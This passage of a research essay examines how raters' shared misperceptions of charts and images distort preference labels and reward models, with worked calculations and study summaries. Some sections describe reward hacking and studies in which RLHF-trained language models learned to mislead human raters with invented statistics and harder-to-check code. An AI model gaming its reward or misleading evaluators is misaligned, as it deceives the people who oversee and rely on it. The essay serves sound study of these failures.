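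One representative scored some of the images again six months later. The researchers compared the two rounds using quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size, so a three-point gap counts nine times as much as a one-point gap. Kappa was 0.54, and most of the changed scores moved by one point.

After looking at examples of changed scores, the researchers concluded that the images were not ambiguous. In several cases the representative had lowered a score after noticing a fault, such as a blindfold on a blind person, an implausible guide dog or a cane used in the wrong setting. The question was about value, but if the representative had overlooked the blindfold, the first score rested on a misperception. We can't estimate an error rate from a few examples involving one person. The second round was also shorter, which may have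 made careful viewing easier.

### Clips with a known winner

A simulator can record the right answer, which these studies lack. Mu, Luan and colleagues (2024) used a simulator in *S-EPOA* to test how well people judge pairs of robot clips. In one task, a simulated two-legged figure had to run as fast as possible. Raters watched two 1.5-second clips and chose the one in which the figure did better. The researchers compared these choices with each clip's true return, the total reward it earned under the task's built-in formula.

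The raters labelled 60 pairs at each size of difference in return, and their choices matched the truth less often as the difference shrank. Mu and colleagues plot the match rates but don't give the numbers. The sample was small, and the raters were the researchers themselves, so they knew the tasks well. Contractors with less experience might do worse.

These are factual errors, because one figure ran faster than the other. A rater could have chosen a wrong label by guessing or because they believed it, and the match rate does not distinguish the two cases.

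The Bradley–Terry model predicts a similar pattern, since raters' choices approach 50–50 as the two clips' scores become equal. One wrong label on a pair of nearly equal clips does little harm, but these errors become a larger problem when developers seek out close pairs. One popular method is to train several reward models and send raters the pairs on which the models' predictions differ most, because those answers seem the most informative.

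Mu and colleagues show mathematically that choosing the pairs on which reward models disagree most tends to select pairs with similar returns. They assume that each model estimates the return with a random error of the same typical size. Suppose the true gap between two clips is 4 points and the models' estimates of it are off by 1 point in either direction. The predicted probability that a rater prefers the better clip then ranges only from 95% to 99%. If the true gap is 0, the same errors produce predictions from 27% to 73%. The models therefore disagree most about the pairs that raters find hardest to tell apart.

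The researchers also tested a simulated rater, which answered at random when the returns of the two runs shown in the clips differed by less than 30% of the recent average. Across four tasks, it could distinguish the clips in only 24% to 36% of the pairs that the popular method selected. Developers can reduce misperception by choosing clearer pairs instead.

The hovering robot hand was a different kind of hard case because it looked like a real grasp but had a much lower true value.

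### Agreement on a wrong answer

Agreement figures can't reveal an error that all the raters share, even when kappa is 1. This is also true when researchers test an automatic judge against people. Elfatairy and colleagues built a judge that agreed with the majority of three raters better than a single rater agreed with the other two, but they note that this doesn't make it more reliable than a person. A judge that made the raters' shared mistakes would score higher on this test than one that got those cases right.

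Keeping only the pairs that raters agree on is a sensible way to remove careless answers and close calls, but it can keep errors that the raters share. Ma and colleagues used this kind of filter, training their reward model on the commissioned pairs for which confidence in the raters' agreement exceeded 95%.

Suppose ten raters each judge 1,000 pairs of captions. In 900 ordinary pairs, each rater independently has a 90% chance of choosing the true caption. In the other 100, a half-hidden boat gives each rater a 95% chance of choosing the false one. If developers keep only unanimous pairs, they keep about 314 ordinary pairs, all labeled correctly, and about 60 hidden-boat pairs, all labeled incorrectly.

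| How developers choose the label | Pairs kept | Share of labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| One rater per pair | 1,000 | 18.5% |
| Majority of ten raters | 1,000 | About 10% |
| Only unanimous pairs | About 374 | About 16% |

The filter removes every independent error here, but it leaves a higher share of wrong labels than a simple majority vote does. It discards 65% of the ordinary pairs but only 40% of the hidden-boat pairs, because raters agree more often when they misjudge the boat than when they judge an ordinary pair correctly.

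A strict filter also favours differences that almost everyone notices. If only three raters in ten spot an extra finger in an image and the rest choose that image for its colours, the raters will rarely be unanimous. Developers will then usually drop the pair, so the reward model will learn nothing about the finger from it.

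## Misread charts

To find errors that raters share, researchers need inputs whose correct answers they already know. Charts are convenient because a researcher can draw one from a table of numbers and ask a question that can be answered from the table.

The researcher can also draw two charts of the same table, one ordinary and one with a feature that tends to mislead, such as an upside-down axis. The data, the question and the right answer stay the same, so if people do worse on the second chart, the drawing is the likely cause. Many tests include a trap answer, the wrong answer that the misleading feature suggests. People who believe what the chart seems to show will pick this answer more often than people who guess. Researchers can therefore use charts to separate misperception from guessing, which they could not do with the match rates for robot clips.

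This works only if the question is about the data. "By what percentage did sales rise?" has a right answer, but "Did sales rise a lot?" is partly a matter of opinion.

### How an accurate table becomes a misleading chart

**Truncated axis.** Suppose a company's sales were 50 in one year and 52 in the next. On a bar chart whose vertical axis starts at 0, the second bar is 4% taller than the first. If the axis starts at 48, the bars have heights of 2 and 4, and sales seem to have doubled. The numbers beside the axis are accurate in both charts.

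For an axis that starts at $b$ and values that rise from $v_1$ to $v_2$, the exaggeration is the rise that the bars show divided by the true rise:

$$\frac{(v_2 - v_1)/(v_1 - b)}{(v_2 - v_1)/v_1} = \frac{v_1}{v_1 - b}$$

Edward Tufte, a writer on statistical graphics, called this kind of ratio the "lie factor" in the 1980s. Here the factor is 50/2 = 25, so a 4% rise looks like a 100% rise. If the axis started at 40, the factor would be 5 and the rise would look like 20%. Truncation isn't always a fault, because a line chart of a patient's temperature that started at zero would make a dangerous fever hard to see.

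Suppose a vision-language model has written two descriptions of the chart whose axis starts at 48, "Sales rose by 4%" and "Sales doubled". A rater who compares the heights of the bars chooses "Sales doubled". As with the harbour captions, the preference pair marks the false statement as better.

An inverted axis places higher values lower on the page, so a rising quantity looks like a falling one. This reverses the chart's message, which a truncated axis would only exaggerate. *Various Misleading Visual Features in Misleading Graphs* (Rho, Rau and colleagues, 2024) reproduces a 2014 Reuters chart that makes gun murders in Florida appear to fall after the state passed its "stand your ground" law.

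**Three-dimensional effects.** Tilting a pie chart away from the viewer makes a slice at the front look larger than an equal slice at the back. The visible rim adds more colour to the front slice.

A designer who replaces bars with pictures may draw a money bag twice as tall to show that sales doubled. If the bag keeps its shape, it is also twice as wide, so it covers four times the area.

Tonglet, Zimny and colleagues (2025), in *Is this chart lying to me?*, collected 2,604 real charts in a dataset called Misviz. About 70% of them were misleading. In 32% of the charts, the sizes of bars or other shapes didn't match the numbers on their labels. Three-dimensional effects appeared in 14% and truncated axes in 9%. These shares don't measure how common misleading charts are in general, because the researchers took many of the charts from websites that collect bad ones.

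### How often people misread them

In an early experiment, Pandey, Rall and colleagues (2015) showed people online either an ordinary or a deceptive version of a chart (*How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*). They tested truncated axes, inverted axes, distorted areas and line charts with stretched proportions. Ezera (2016) summarized the study for a chart-software company in *Study Asks, How Deceptive are Deceptive Visualizations?*, and reports 330 participants and describes the effects as "rather large".

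Rho and colleagues compared more features. They gave 78 American undergraduates 112 charts, half of them misleading, and dropped ten students who had failed more than two of six very easy questions. Each misleading chart had an ordinary twin with the same data and the same question. These are some of the results for the remaining 68 students:

| Chart and feature | Correct on ordinary chart | Correct on misleading chart |
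|---|---|---|
| Line chart, uneven time intervals | 95% | 8% |
| Line chart, two vertical axes with different scales | 81% | 16% |
| Line chart, inverted axis | 97% | 17% |
| Pie chart, three-dimensional | 75% | 21% |
| Bar chart, three-dimensional | 90% | 52% |
| Line chart, truncated axis | 88% | 59% |
| Bar chart, truncated axis | 87% | 61% |
| Bar chart, pictures instead of bars | 96% | 92% |

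The students did worse than chance on questions about uneven time intervals. These questions offered three to six options, so guessing would have produced at least 17% correct answers, but the students got 8% right. The charts themselves must have misled most of them in the same way.

Rho and colleagues' figures don't support their claim that truncated axes have a negligible effect. They report an odds ratio of 1.4 for truncated bar charts, but the students' accuracy implies a ratio of about 4, since the odds of a correct answer were 6.5 to 1 on the ordinary charts and 1.6 to 1 on the truncated ones.

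Their scoring was also lenient. For truncated charts, students typed in an estimate, and the cut-off for a correct answer was the geometric mean of the true ratio and the ratio of the bars' heights. On the chart of 50 and 52, the true ratio is 1.04 and the bars' ratio is 2, so the cut-off would be about 1.44. A student who thought sales had risen by 30%, when they had risen by 4%, would have been marked correct.

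The students took only about 13 seconds per question because the instructions asked them to read the charts as they would on social media. More time might have helped, but the paid contractors who judged robot clips in 2017 were even faster, so this pace is realistic for raters.

*Truncating Bar Graphs Persistently Misleads Viewers* (Yang, Restrepo and Stanley, 2019) reports five studies in which 83.5% of participants judged differences to be larger when the axis was truncated. The effect persisted after participants were taught about truncation, so a warning may not solve the problem. PhD students in both quantitative fields and the humanities were susceptible, and people's skill with graphs did not predict how strongly truncation affected them.

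*Misleading graphs in context* reports weaker effects from a randomised experiment on a representative sample of Americans. Truncating the axis of a line chart changed people's estimates of percentages, but mainly among people with low graph literacy. When participants had to make a decision based on the chart, the accompanying story mattered more than the axis.

The type of chart may explain part of the conflict. A bar's length represents its value, so cutting off the bottom makes the lengths disproportionate to the values, while a line chart shows values by position. However, Rho and colleagues found that truncation reduced accuracy by similar amounts for bars and lines. The studies also measured different things, and a person can overestimate a difference but still make the same decision.

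Accurate text beside a deceptive chart doesn't reliably stop readers from misreading it either. *Interpretations of Data in Ethical vs. Unethical Data Visualizations* (O'Brien, 2017) surveyed 256 people, pairing charts with a paragraph of correct explanation. Those who saw the deceptive charts still misinterpreted the information. This matters for raters, who often see a chart next to a written answer.

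Warnings have limited effect partly because people can notice a misleading feature without correcting for it. In *Debunking misleading graphs effectively*, many young adults in vocational education remarked that the axis of a bar chart did not start at zero, but only a few added that this exaggerated the difference. Before any teaching, none of them named the three-dimensional effect in pie charts as misleading.

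Even experienced readers find it hard to name what is wrong with a chart. For part of Misviz, Tonglet and colleagues hired raters with PhDs and gave them definitions and examples of 12 misleading features. The raters' agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.53 on the misleading features and 0.71 on the type of chart. Some of the disagreement about features comes from overlapping categories. For example, a time axis that runs backwards could count as inverted or as having its items in the wrong order.

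### How vision-language models do

Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025), in *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, tested 19 models from 2023 and 2024. On 143 misleading charts the models averaged 26.4%, when random guessing would have scored 25.6%. Two of the test's sources, called CALVI and CHARTOM, also have scores for people:

| | People, ordinary charts | People, misleading charts | Models, ordinary charts | Models, misleading charts |
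|---|---|---|---|---|
| CALVI | 80% | 39% | 52% | 24% |
| CHARTOM | 89% | 49% | 48% | 22% |

People and models both lost about half their accuracy on misleading charts. The models scored lower on these charts mainly because they were worse at reading charts of any kind.

The researchers then had three of the models convert each chart into a table and gave only the table to a text model. Accuracy on misleading charts rose by 15 to 20 percentage points, which is good evidence that the way the charts were drawn had caused many of the errors. But mistakes in the extracted tables lowered accuracy on ordinary charts for two of the three models.

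*Misleading ChartQA*, a larger test with 3,026 questions, separates trap answers from other wrong answers. Chen, Song and colleagues (2025), who describe it in *Unmasking Deceptive Visuals*, tried 16 models on a fifth of the questions, and the best scored 47.95%. If a model answered at random, about 34% of its wrong answers would be traps. The published averages show how far each feature departs from that:

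| Feature | Correct | Trap answer | Other wrong answer | Traps as a share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed scale direction | 24% | 67% | 9% | 89% |
| Two axes | 33% | 36% | 31% | 53% |
| Badly chosen axis range, such as truncation | 29% | 33% | 38% | 47% |
| Shapes out of proportion to the data | 41% | 19% | 41% | 31% |

Reversed scales clearly misled the models. The models also often gave wrong answers about charts with disproportionate shapes, but on average the shapes did not mislead them. Their wrong answers matched the one the shapes suggested about as often as chance would predict, so the errors had some other cause, such as misreading a label.

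Spotting that a chart is misleading is a separate skill from reading it correctly. On Misviz, GPT-4.1 correctly classified 84% of charts as misleading or not, though always answering "misleading" would have scored about 70%. OpenAI's o3 was the best model at identifying exactly which misleading features a chart contained, and it succeeded on 59% of the misleading charts. Tonglet and colleagues attributed 14 of 30 sampled GPT-4.1 errors to misapplied definitions and 10 to misjudging the sizes of bars, slices or other shapes.

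### When a misread chart leads to a wrong action

The newest results concern web agents, which are models that operate a browser for a user. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (Li, Han and colleagues, October 2026) presents a test with 140 pairs of tasks. In each task, an agent opens a dashboard, reads a chart, and chooses an option on a form. The two tasks in each pair differ only in the chart.

Across 13 models, the average success rate was 77.4% with ordinary charts and 43.2% with misleading ones. Claude Opus 4.8 did best on the misleading charts, at 54.3%. In 689 cases, a model succeeded with the ordinary chart and failed with the misleading one. In 616 of these (89%), the model submitted the action that the chart's trap suggested. Models that did better on ordinary charts were no better at repeating their successes with the misleading versions. The newest models in the test were GPT-5.6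 and Claude Opus 4.8, so later ones may do better.

In one task, the agent must flag a city's largest source of water. The chart's labels give 41.2% for surface water and 29.8% for groundwater, but the groundwater bar is taller. Claude Opus 4.7 first selected groundwater, citing the tallest bar. At the next step it listed the printed percentages and switched to surface water, the correct answer. Li and colleagues chose this case as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often agents recover.

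Warnings helped the agents only a little. When the researchers warned six models that the chart might be misleading and told them to check its axes, scales and labels, average success on misleading charts rose from 40.8% to 45.6%. A more detailed checklist, tested with GPT-5.4 in a different browser system, raised successes from 57 to 60 out of 140 tasks. With the checklist, the model succeeded on 20 tasks it had failed without it, but failed 17 others it had previously completed.

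Some of these failures aren't misperceptions. In 34 of the 140 pairs, the misleading element is a written note that the data don't support, and in 26 it is the selection of data. An agent could read every bar in such a chart correctly and still draw a conclusion that goes beyond what the chart shows. Li and colleagues don't report success rates separately for these tasks and those with distorted drawings.

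### Whether people and models make the same errors

People and models share some errors but not others. The figures for people below come from the students in Rho and colleagues' study, and the figures for models come from the 19 models tested in 2025.

| Feature | People correct | Models correct |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted axis | 17% | 28% |
| Two axes | 16% | 36% |
| Truncated axis | About 60% | 25% |
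| Pictures whose area misleads | 92% | 7% |

Inverted axes misled both people and models. Pictures with misleading areas hardly affected people, but the models failed on them. Charts with dual axes were harder for people than for the models. Tonglet and colleagues also report that both had difficulty with three-dimensional effects.

These comparisons are rough. The models' averages cover charts from several sources, while the students saw only one set. The models' numerical answers also had to be within 5% of the true value, a much stricter standard than the one applied to the students. The gap on truncated axes may therefore be smaller than it looks.

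Tonglet and colleagues also asked the models to rate the size of a difference shown in ordinary and misleading charts of the same data. Ratings ran from 1 ("a little") to 6 ("a lot"). The models gave significantly higher ratings when a bar or line chart had a truncated axis, and the average shifts were close to those that earlier researchers had found in people. The result is preliminary because the test used only one pair of charts of each kind.

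If models and people misread charts in similar ways, that doesn't show that the models learned the errors from people. Most charts place larger values higher, so a model that has learned from ordinary charts to expect this will misread an inverted one, even if no rater ever did. Experiments on visual illusions are hard to interpret for the same reason.

### From a misread chart to a learned reward

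None of these experiments collected preference pairs from raters who had misread a chart, or trained a reward model on such pairs. Any effect of misread charts on a learned reward is therefore inferred from how people read charts and how reward models learn.

The inference is fairly strong for inverted axes. If raters choosing between "murders fell" and "murders rose" erred as often as the students in Rho and colleagues' study, about 83% would choose the false statement. The Bradley–Terry model would then score it about 1.6 points above the true one. For truncated bar charts, with 61% of raters correct, the true statement would still score higher, but the gap would shrink from about 1.9 points to 0.4.

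Real raters could do better than this, because a description such as "Sales rose by 4%" gives them a specific number to check against the axis. They could also do worse if the false description points out the pattern the misleading feature creates. An experiment could settle this by showing raters both descriptions beside an ordinary or a misleading version of the same chart.

*Navigating the Mirage* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that rewards can change how a model reads charts. The researchers built a system around a small open model that inspects enlarged views of a chart's axes and legend, extracts the printed numbers, and resolves any conflict between the two. They trained it first on worked examples and then by reinforcement learning with a penalty for trap answers, which they could apply because they knew the right answers. Accuracy on misleading charts rose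 from 45.57% to 74.43%, though most of the gain came before the reinforcement learning began.

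## When rating errors average out and when they become the goal

Developers who train on millions of comparisons have a reasonable argument for not worrying much about raters' mistakes. Any single label may be wrong, but mistakes in favour of one output should cancel out mistakes in favour of the other, and the reward model learns from the total. The argument has four premises:

1. Errors do not depend on what is pictured.
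2. Fewer than half of the labels are wrong.
3. There are many labels.
4. Training does not seek out the inputs on which raters err.

When all four are true, the argument works, and a short calculation shows why.

### What random errors do to a score

Suppose raters who never slipped would prefer output A to output B with probability $P$. Suppose also that a slip reverses each label with probability $e$, whatever the outputs show. Output A then wins a comparison if the rater prefers A and doesn't slip, or prefers B and does:

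$$P' = P(1-e) + (1-P)e = (1-2e)P + e$$

If $P = 0.8$ and $e = 0.1$, output A wins 74% of comparisons instead of 80%. The gap between the two Bradley–Terry scores shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05, but A still has the higher score. Subtracting one half from both sides shows that this holds in general:

$$P' - \tfrac{1}{2} = (1-2e)\left(P - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

The argument needs most labels to be right. As long as the error rate $e$ is below one half, the output that raters prefer wins more than half of its comparisons. At exactly one half the labels are coin flips, and above that the worse output wins most comparisons.

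In 2017, Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random. This means $e = 0.05$, because half of random answers match the rater's real preference.

Random errors compress large gaps more than small ones. With an error rate of $e = 0.1$, no output can win more than 90% of its comparisons, so a true gap of 5 points looks like a gap of about 2.1. Developers who know the error rate can undo this by correcting the training loss.

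More labels make up for the lost signal. If a fraction $e$ of labels are flipped, ordering two almost equally good outputs with the same confidence takes about $1/(1-2e)^2$ times as many labels as it would with no flips. That is 1.6 times as many if 10% of labels are flipped, and 25 times as many if 40% are.

### Errors that depend on the picture

Now take the harbour photograph again. Suppose 70% of raters miss the half-hidden fifth boat, and each rater picks the caption that matches their own count 90% of the time. The accurate caption wins when a rater who saw five boats chooses as intended, or when a rater who saw four slips:

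$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.1 = 0.34$$

The accurate caption wins 34% of comparisons, so its score settles about 0.66 points below the false caption's. The false caption scores higher because raters miss the boat. The 10% of slips are random and only shrink the gap.

Collecting more labels makes this worse. A single rater picks the accurate caption 34% of the time, but a majority of nine raters picks it about 16% of the time, and a majority of 99 less than 0.1%. The false caption becomes the more common choice once more than half of raters fail to notice the boat, however carefully they record their choices.

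The error rate for the whole dataset will not reveal the problem. In the earlier example with 900 ordinary pairs and 100 hidden-boat pairs, only 18.5% of single labels were wrong overall, but 95% were wrong on the hidden-boat pairs. The premise that most labels are right has to hold for each kind of input separately. It failed for inverted line charts, which 83% of students misread.

A policy in training can turn a modest majority among raters into near certainty. Under the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, the best policy, a result on which direct preference optimisation also relies, is

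$$\frac{\pi(\text{five})}{\pi(\text{four})} = \frac{\pi_0(\text{five})}{\pi_0(\text{four})} \times e^{(r_{\text{five}} - r_{\text{four}})/\beta}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting model's probability of writing each caption, $\pi$ is the trained policy's, and $\beta$ is the penalty weight. Suppose the starting model has accurate vision and writes "five" 90% of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the score gap of −0.66 lowers this to 82%. With $\beta = 0.1$, it falls to about 1%.

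The same formula explains why random errors do so little damage. If a policy starts at even odds and $\beta$ is 0.1, it ends up choosing the better output more than 99.99% of the time whether the score gap is 1.39 or 1.05. Underestimating the gap therefore makes little difference after training, but if errors reverse the gap's sign, the policy can end up choosing the worse output almost every time.

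Chong, Hong and Manning (2022) compared random and human errors in *Detecting Label Errors by using Pre-Trained Language Models*. They used 1,827 tweets in which experts had labelled each word's part of speech. Crowd workers had later labelled the same words, and their majority vote differed from the experts' label on 20.46% of words. The researchers made one version of the data by replacing correct labels with random ones, and another by replacing them with the crowd workers' mistakes. They trained a language model on each version, with up to about 20% of labels wrong, and tested it against both the corrupted labels and the experts' labels.

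Accuracy on the experts' labels stayed high even at the highest rates of random error, but it fell steadily as human errors increased. The researchers attribute this difference to human errors being correlated with the text, which lets a model learn the pattern behind them. On the harder kinds of human error, accuracy measured against the corrupted labels appeared to rise while true accuracy fell.

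Chong and colleagues also cite earlier experiments in which neural networks still did well when random labels outnumbered the original ones by 100 to 1. This works because random labels are spread evenly over all the categories, so the correct label remains slightly more common than any other. A preference pair has only two possible winners, which leaves no such margin.

The study concerns grammar, and some of the crowd's "errors" may come from not knowing the experts' conventions. But it shows that results from tests with randomly flipped labels do not carry over to errors that people share. Human errors are also harder to filter out. The model's penalty on randomly mislabelled words was high enough to set them apart, but its penalty on human errors overlapped with its penalty on correctly labelled words.

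### When training finds the errors

The remaining premise is that training does not make the outputs raters misjudge more common. Suppose raters are right about most outputs but wrongly approve a few kinds of bad ones. These might be rare in a fixed set of outputs. But a policy chooses its own outputs, and it gets more reward for producing the ones raters approve, including the bad ones.

Best-of-N selection shows this in its simplest form. A model generates N outputs, and a judge keeps one that it approves. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) proves that the judge's two kinds of error have very different effects here. False approvals put a ceiling on accuracy, while false rejections only slow progress. If a share $p$ of the outputs is right, and the judge approves a share $\alpha$ of wrong outputs and rejects a share $\beta'$ of right ones, the ceiling is the share of approved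 outputs that are right:

$$\frac{p(1-\beta')}{p(1-\beta') + (1-p)\alpha}$$

Suppose half of a model's captions are right, and the judge approves 40% of the wrong ones and rejects 10% of the right ones. An approved caption is then right 69% of the time, and generating a thousand captions instead of ten doesn't help. If the judge instead rejected 40% of the right captions but never approved a wrong one, ten captions would give a 97% chance of getting at least one right caption approved.

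Unlike best-of-N selection, reinforcement learning changes the model itself, so wrong outputs that win approval can become more common. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested for this with two text tasks in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one, a language model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its answer. The raters, 35 experienced readers, had three minutes to decide which of two answers was right. In the other, the model wrote a program, and 10 engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to check it, using their own tests if they wished.

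The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one built for the task and one based on general chatbot preferences. For programming they imitated raters with a simple rule that rewarded a program if it passed the two easiest tests. Real people then rated the outputs from before and after training:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong outputs that raters approved |
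|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last column covers only problems the model got wrong both before and after training. The share of correct outputs barely changed in any of the three settings, so the extra approval was mostly unearned. Raters spent slightly longer on each program after training (558 seconds, up from 540), so they had not become lazier.

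These raters held false beliefs about checkable facts, but their visual perception was not at fault. Some believed invented statistics and quotations. Others reviewed code that had become harder to read, and the faulty programs passed the few simple tests they wrote.

The evidence is also weaker than the table suggests. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026), Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reported major faults in the original paper's code. During training, the software cut the passages so short that 86–88% of examples no longer contained the information needed to answer. The reward models never received the passage. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model learned to give the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time.

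They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to a newer language model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward rose with it. When they withheld part of the passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They repaired only one of the three settings, the one with the general reward, and did not repeat the study with human raters. In programming, the software had cut off roughly 30% of the problem descriptions. This fault was milder, but nobody has measured its effect on the results.

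According to Chandna and colleagues, Wen and colleagues defended the reward model's limited information as realistic because human raters often can't check everything either. That is true of many raters, but the limit narrows what the experiment shows. A reward model without the passage can only score how convincing an answer sounds, so it is like a rater who can't see the hidden boat. The original policy usually couldn't find the right answer, so training could only make it more persuasive. The repaired policy could find the right answer, and giving it was a good way to earn reward. The robot hand fits the same pattern, since hovering was easier than grasping.

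Later experiments with AI judges point the same way. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026), a model trained by self-play won more approval from its judge while its accuracy stayed flat. If the model is right a share $a$ of the time, the gap between approval and accuracy is

$$\text{approval} - a = (1-a) \times \text{false approval rate} - a \times \text{false rejection rate}$$

If a model is right half the time, and a judge rejects 20% of right answers and approves 30% of wrong ones, the approval rate is 5 points higher than the model's accuracy. If training raises the share of wrong answers approved to 48%, the gap grows to 14 points with no gain in accuracy.

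A judge that could see the candidate's answer while working out its own approved 71.9% of wrong answers, but only 1.2% when it had to commit to its own answer first. However, *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors* (2026) found that committing first fails when the judge can't do the task. In both runs of such a task, it made the results worse, and in one of them the selected outputs were exactly as accurate as the judge's own answer. Similarly, a rater who counts four boats before reading the captions would favour captions that say four.

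### Flawed images with high scores

In many cases in image generation, scores rise while quality falls. Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*, trained a reward model on about 5 million votes from Arena, a website where people compare images without knowing which generator made them, and then trained the image generator FLUX.2-dev to maximise the reward model's score. The score kept rising, but image quality soon levelled off and then declined. The best version from this run was at best about even with the original FLUX.2-dev, winning 50.7% of comparisons judged by Gemini 3.5 Flash and 41.7% of those judged by GPT-5.4.

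More votes helped in a fuller version of the training, which also rewarded images for matching the prompt. The win rate over the untrained generator was 53.7% with 10,000 votes, 60.7% with 100,000, 61.1% with 500,000 and 64.2% with all of them, though each figure comes from a single run. When the generator trained on preferences alone, it exploited the reward model even with 5 million votes.

Some exploits remained after the fuller training too. The researchers examined 205 cases in which the best version failed and found two recurring faults. The generator added garbled text that the prompt hadn't requested, such as on a napkin, and it drifted towards photorealism when the prompt asked for a storybook illustration.

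Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, studied the faults that arise under different rewards. They trained four versions of the image generator Janus-Pro, each with a different reward: HPS, a model of human preferences; an object detector that checks whether the requested things are present; a model that checks how well the image matches the prompt; and a combination of HPS and the detector. Training with HPS produced oversaturated colours, and training with the detector or the prompt checker produced simple scenes centred on one object. All four versions produced structural artefacts, such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

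To test whether reward models penalise such artefacts, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images for the same prompts, in which people had judged one image free of artefacts and the other flawed. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs (53%), close to chance. ImageReward, also trained on human preferences, did best among the existing models at 68%, counting ties as half. The object detector scored both images equally in 143 pairs.

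### Three explanations for the artefacts

High scores for flawed images could come from raters' misperception, but there are two other explanations:

- **Raters did not see the flaw.** They overlooked the sixth finger, and their labels rewarded the image as if the hand were normal.
- **Raters saw the flaw, but the reward model did not learn it.** The flaw may have been too rare in the data, or too small for the model to detect. Raters may also have noticed it and still chosen the image for its colours.
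- **The policy left the range of the rated data.** It found images unlike any that raters had judged, and the reward model's guesses about them were wrong.

Artefacts can occur even when preference raters don't misperceive the input. They also appeared when the only reward came from an object detector, which isn't trained on preference pairs. Such a detector checks that a racket is present but isn't designed to check whether it is warped.

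Hong and colleagues' 202 pairs show that people can see these flaws and that reward models often fail to penalise them. They don't show what the original raters saw, because the people who sorted the pairs were looking for artefacts, while the raters behind HPS were choosing the image they preferred. The test also can't distinguish a reward model that never learned about a flaw from one that scores unfamiliar images unreliably.

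Other cases rule out misperception more clearly. In *AutoRubric-T2I*, Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026) trained a generator against HPSv3, the reward model that Ma and colleagues built from their preference dataset. The prompt was for a chef's hat hidden behind a snowball. The trained generator added a person, and the image still scored highly. Raters wouldn't overlook a person in the middle of a picture, so the likelier cause is that they tend to like pictures of people, and the reward model carried that preference over to prompts where it didn't belong.

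New human ratings can also show that people reject what the reward model favours. *Large-scale Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models* (Zhang, Tzeng and colleagues, 2024) compared five ways of training an image generator to score highly on ImageReward, a model meant to predict which images people prefer. One method, ReFL, had the highest score at 1.290, while the researchers' own method scored 0.845. But when people compared the images, the researchers' method came first and ReFL came fourth. ReFL's images were often overloaded with detail and fine-grained noise. Its training had exploited the reward model without fooling human raters.

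This result is consistent with a policy that has moved outside the range of the rated data, and the way training uses scores can cause that. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a common method that generates several images for a prompt, subtracts their average score from each score, and divides by the spread. With two images, scores of 0.700 and 0.701 become −1 and +1, as would scores of 0.2 and 0.9. A tiny quirk of the reward model then influences training as much as a large difference in quality. In the paper's experiments, one reward model led to oversaturated images and another to unnaturally dark ones.

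Wang and colleagues replaced the scores with the share of pairwise comparisons that each image won, and reported that these faults largely disappeared. On their test of how well images follow prompts, the result rose from 63.6 with the best score-based reward to 69.5. They also switched to a different reward model, so the change in method may not explain the whole gain.

How often raters overlook artefacts is unknown, but they don't look for long. In *Gaze patterns predict preference and confidence in pairwise AI image evaluation*, Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues (2026) tracked the eyes of 30 people during 1,800 comparisons. On average, people looked at the image they chose for 2.30 seconds and at the other for 2.13 seconds, with about ten fixations on each. A small flaw could easily fall between fixations. But the researchers had removed images with severe artefacts and did not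 analyse which parts of an image people looked at.

Eldesokey, Ramazanova and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Aligned Annotation for Reliable Evaluation in Text-to-Image Generation*, offer some evidence that people notice more than their ratings show. Six professional raters scored images from 1 to 5 for realism and freedom from artefacts, and their agreement was low (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.39). When the same raters painted over the flawed areas instead, agreement on how much of the image was flawed rose to 0.82. Perhaps they had seen the same flaws when scoring and differed only in how many points to deduct. But painting also makes people search the whole image, so they may have found flaws they had missed when scoring.

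The evidence therefore shows that reward models miss flaws that people can see and that training exploits this, but not that the original raters overlooked the flaws. Researchers could test whether they did by asking raters to mark any faults right after choosing an image, then again after pointing out where to look. A rater who marks an extra finger before the hint had seen it and preferred the image anyway, while one who marks it only afterward had probably missed it.

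### When the model sees more than its raters

When raters overlook something in the input, training can also penalize a model for being right. The captioning model initially counted five boats in this photograph 90% of the time, but its raters overlooked one, so training taught it to stop reporting a boat it could detect.

Under the best-of-N theorem, false rejections only slow progress, but this result assumes that a right answer always has some chance of approval and that the judge eventually approves one. It doesn't help here because rejecting the true caption in a preference pair also means approving the false one. And if most raters overlook the same boat, further attempts at the true caption will keep losing.

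Labels can penalize an accurate judge in the same way. In a text experiment, *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) used automatic labels that recorded whether an answer repeated a particular false claim. AI judges had to flag any factual error, but when they flagged an answer that had avoided the claim, the flag was scored as a false alarm. People reviewed 25 of these flags and found that 22 had caught a different, genuine error. In two other cases the label was wrong, and one was unclear. A judge trained on those labels would learn to ignore real errors.

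Developers may not notice the loss, because their tests often use the same kind of labels. On the tweets that Chong and colleagues studied, a model that agreed with the experts on every word would score 79.5% against the crowd's labels, while a model that copied the crowd's mistakes could score 100%.

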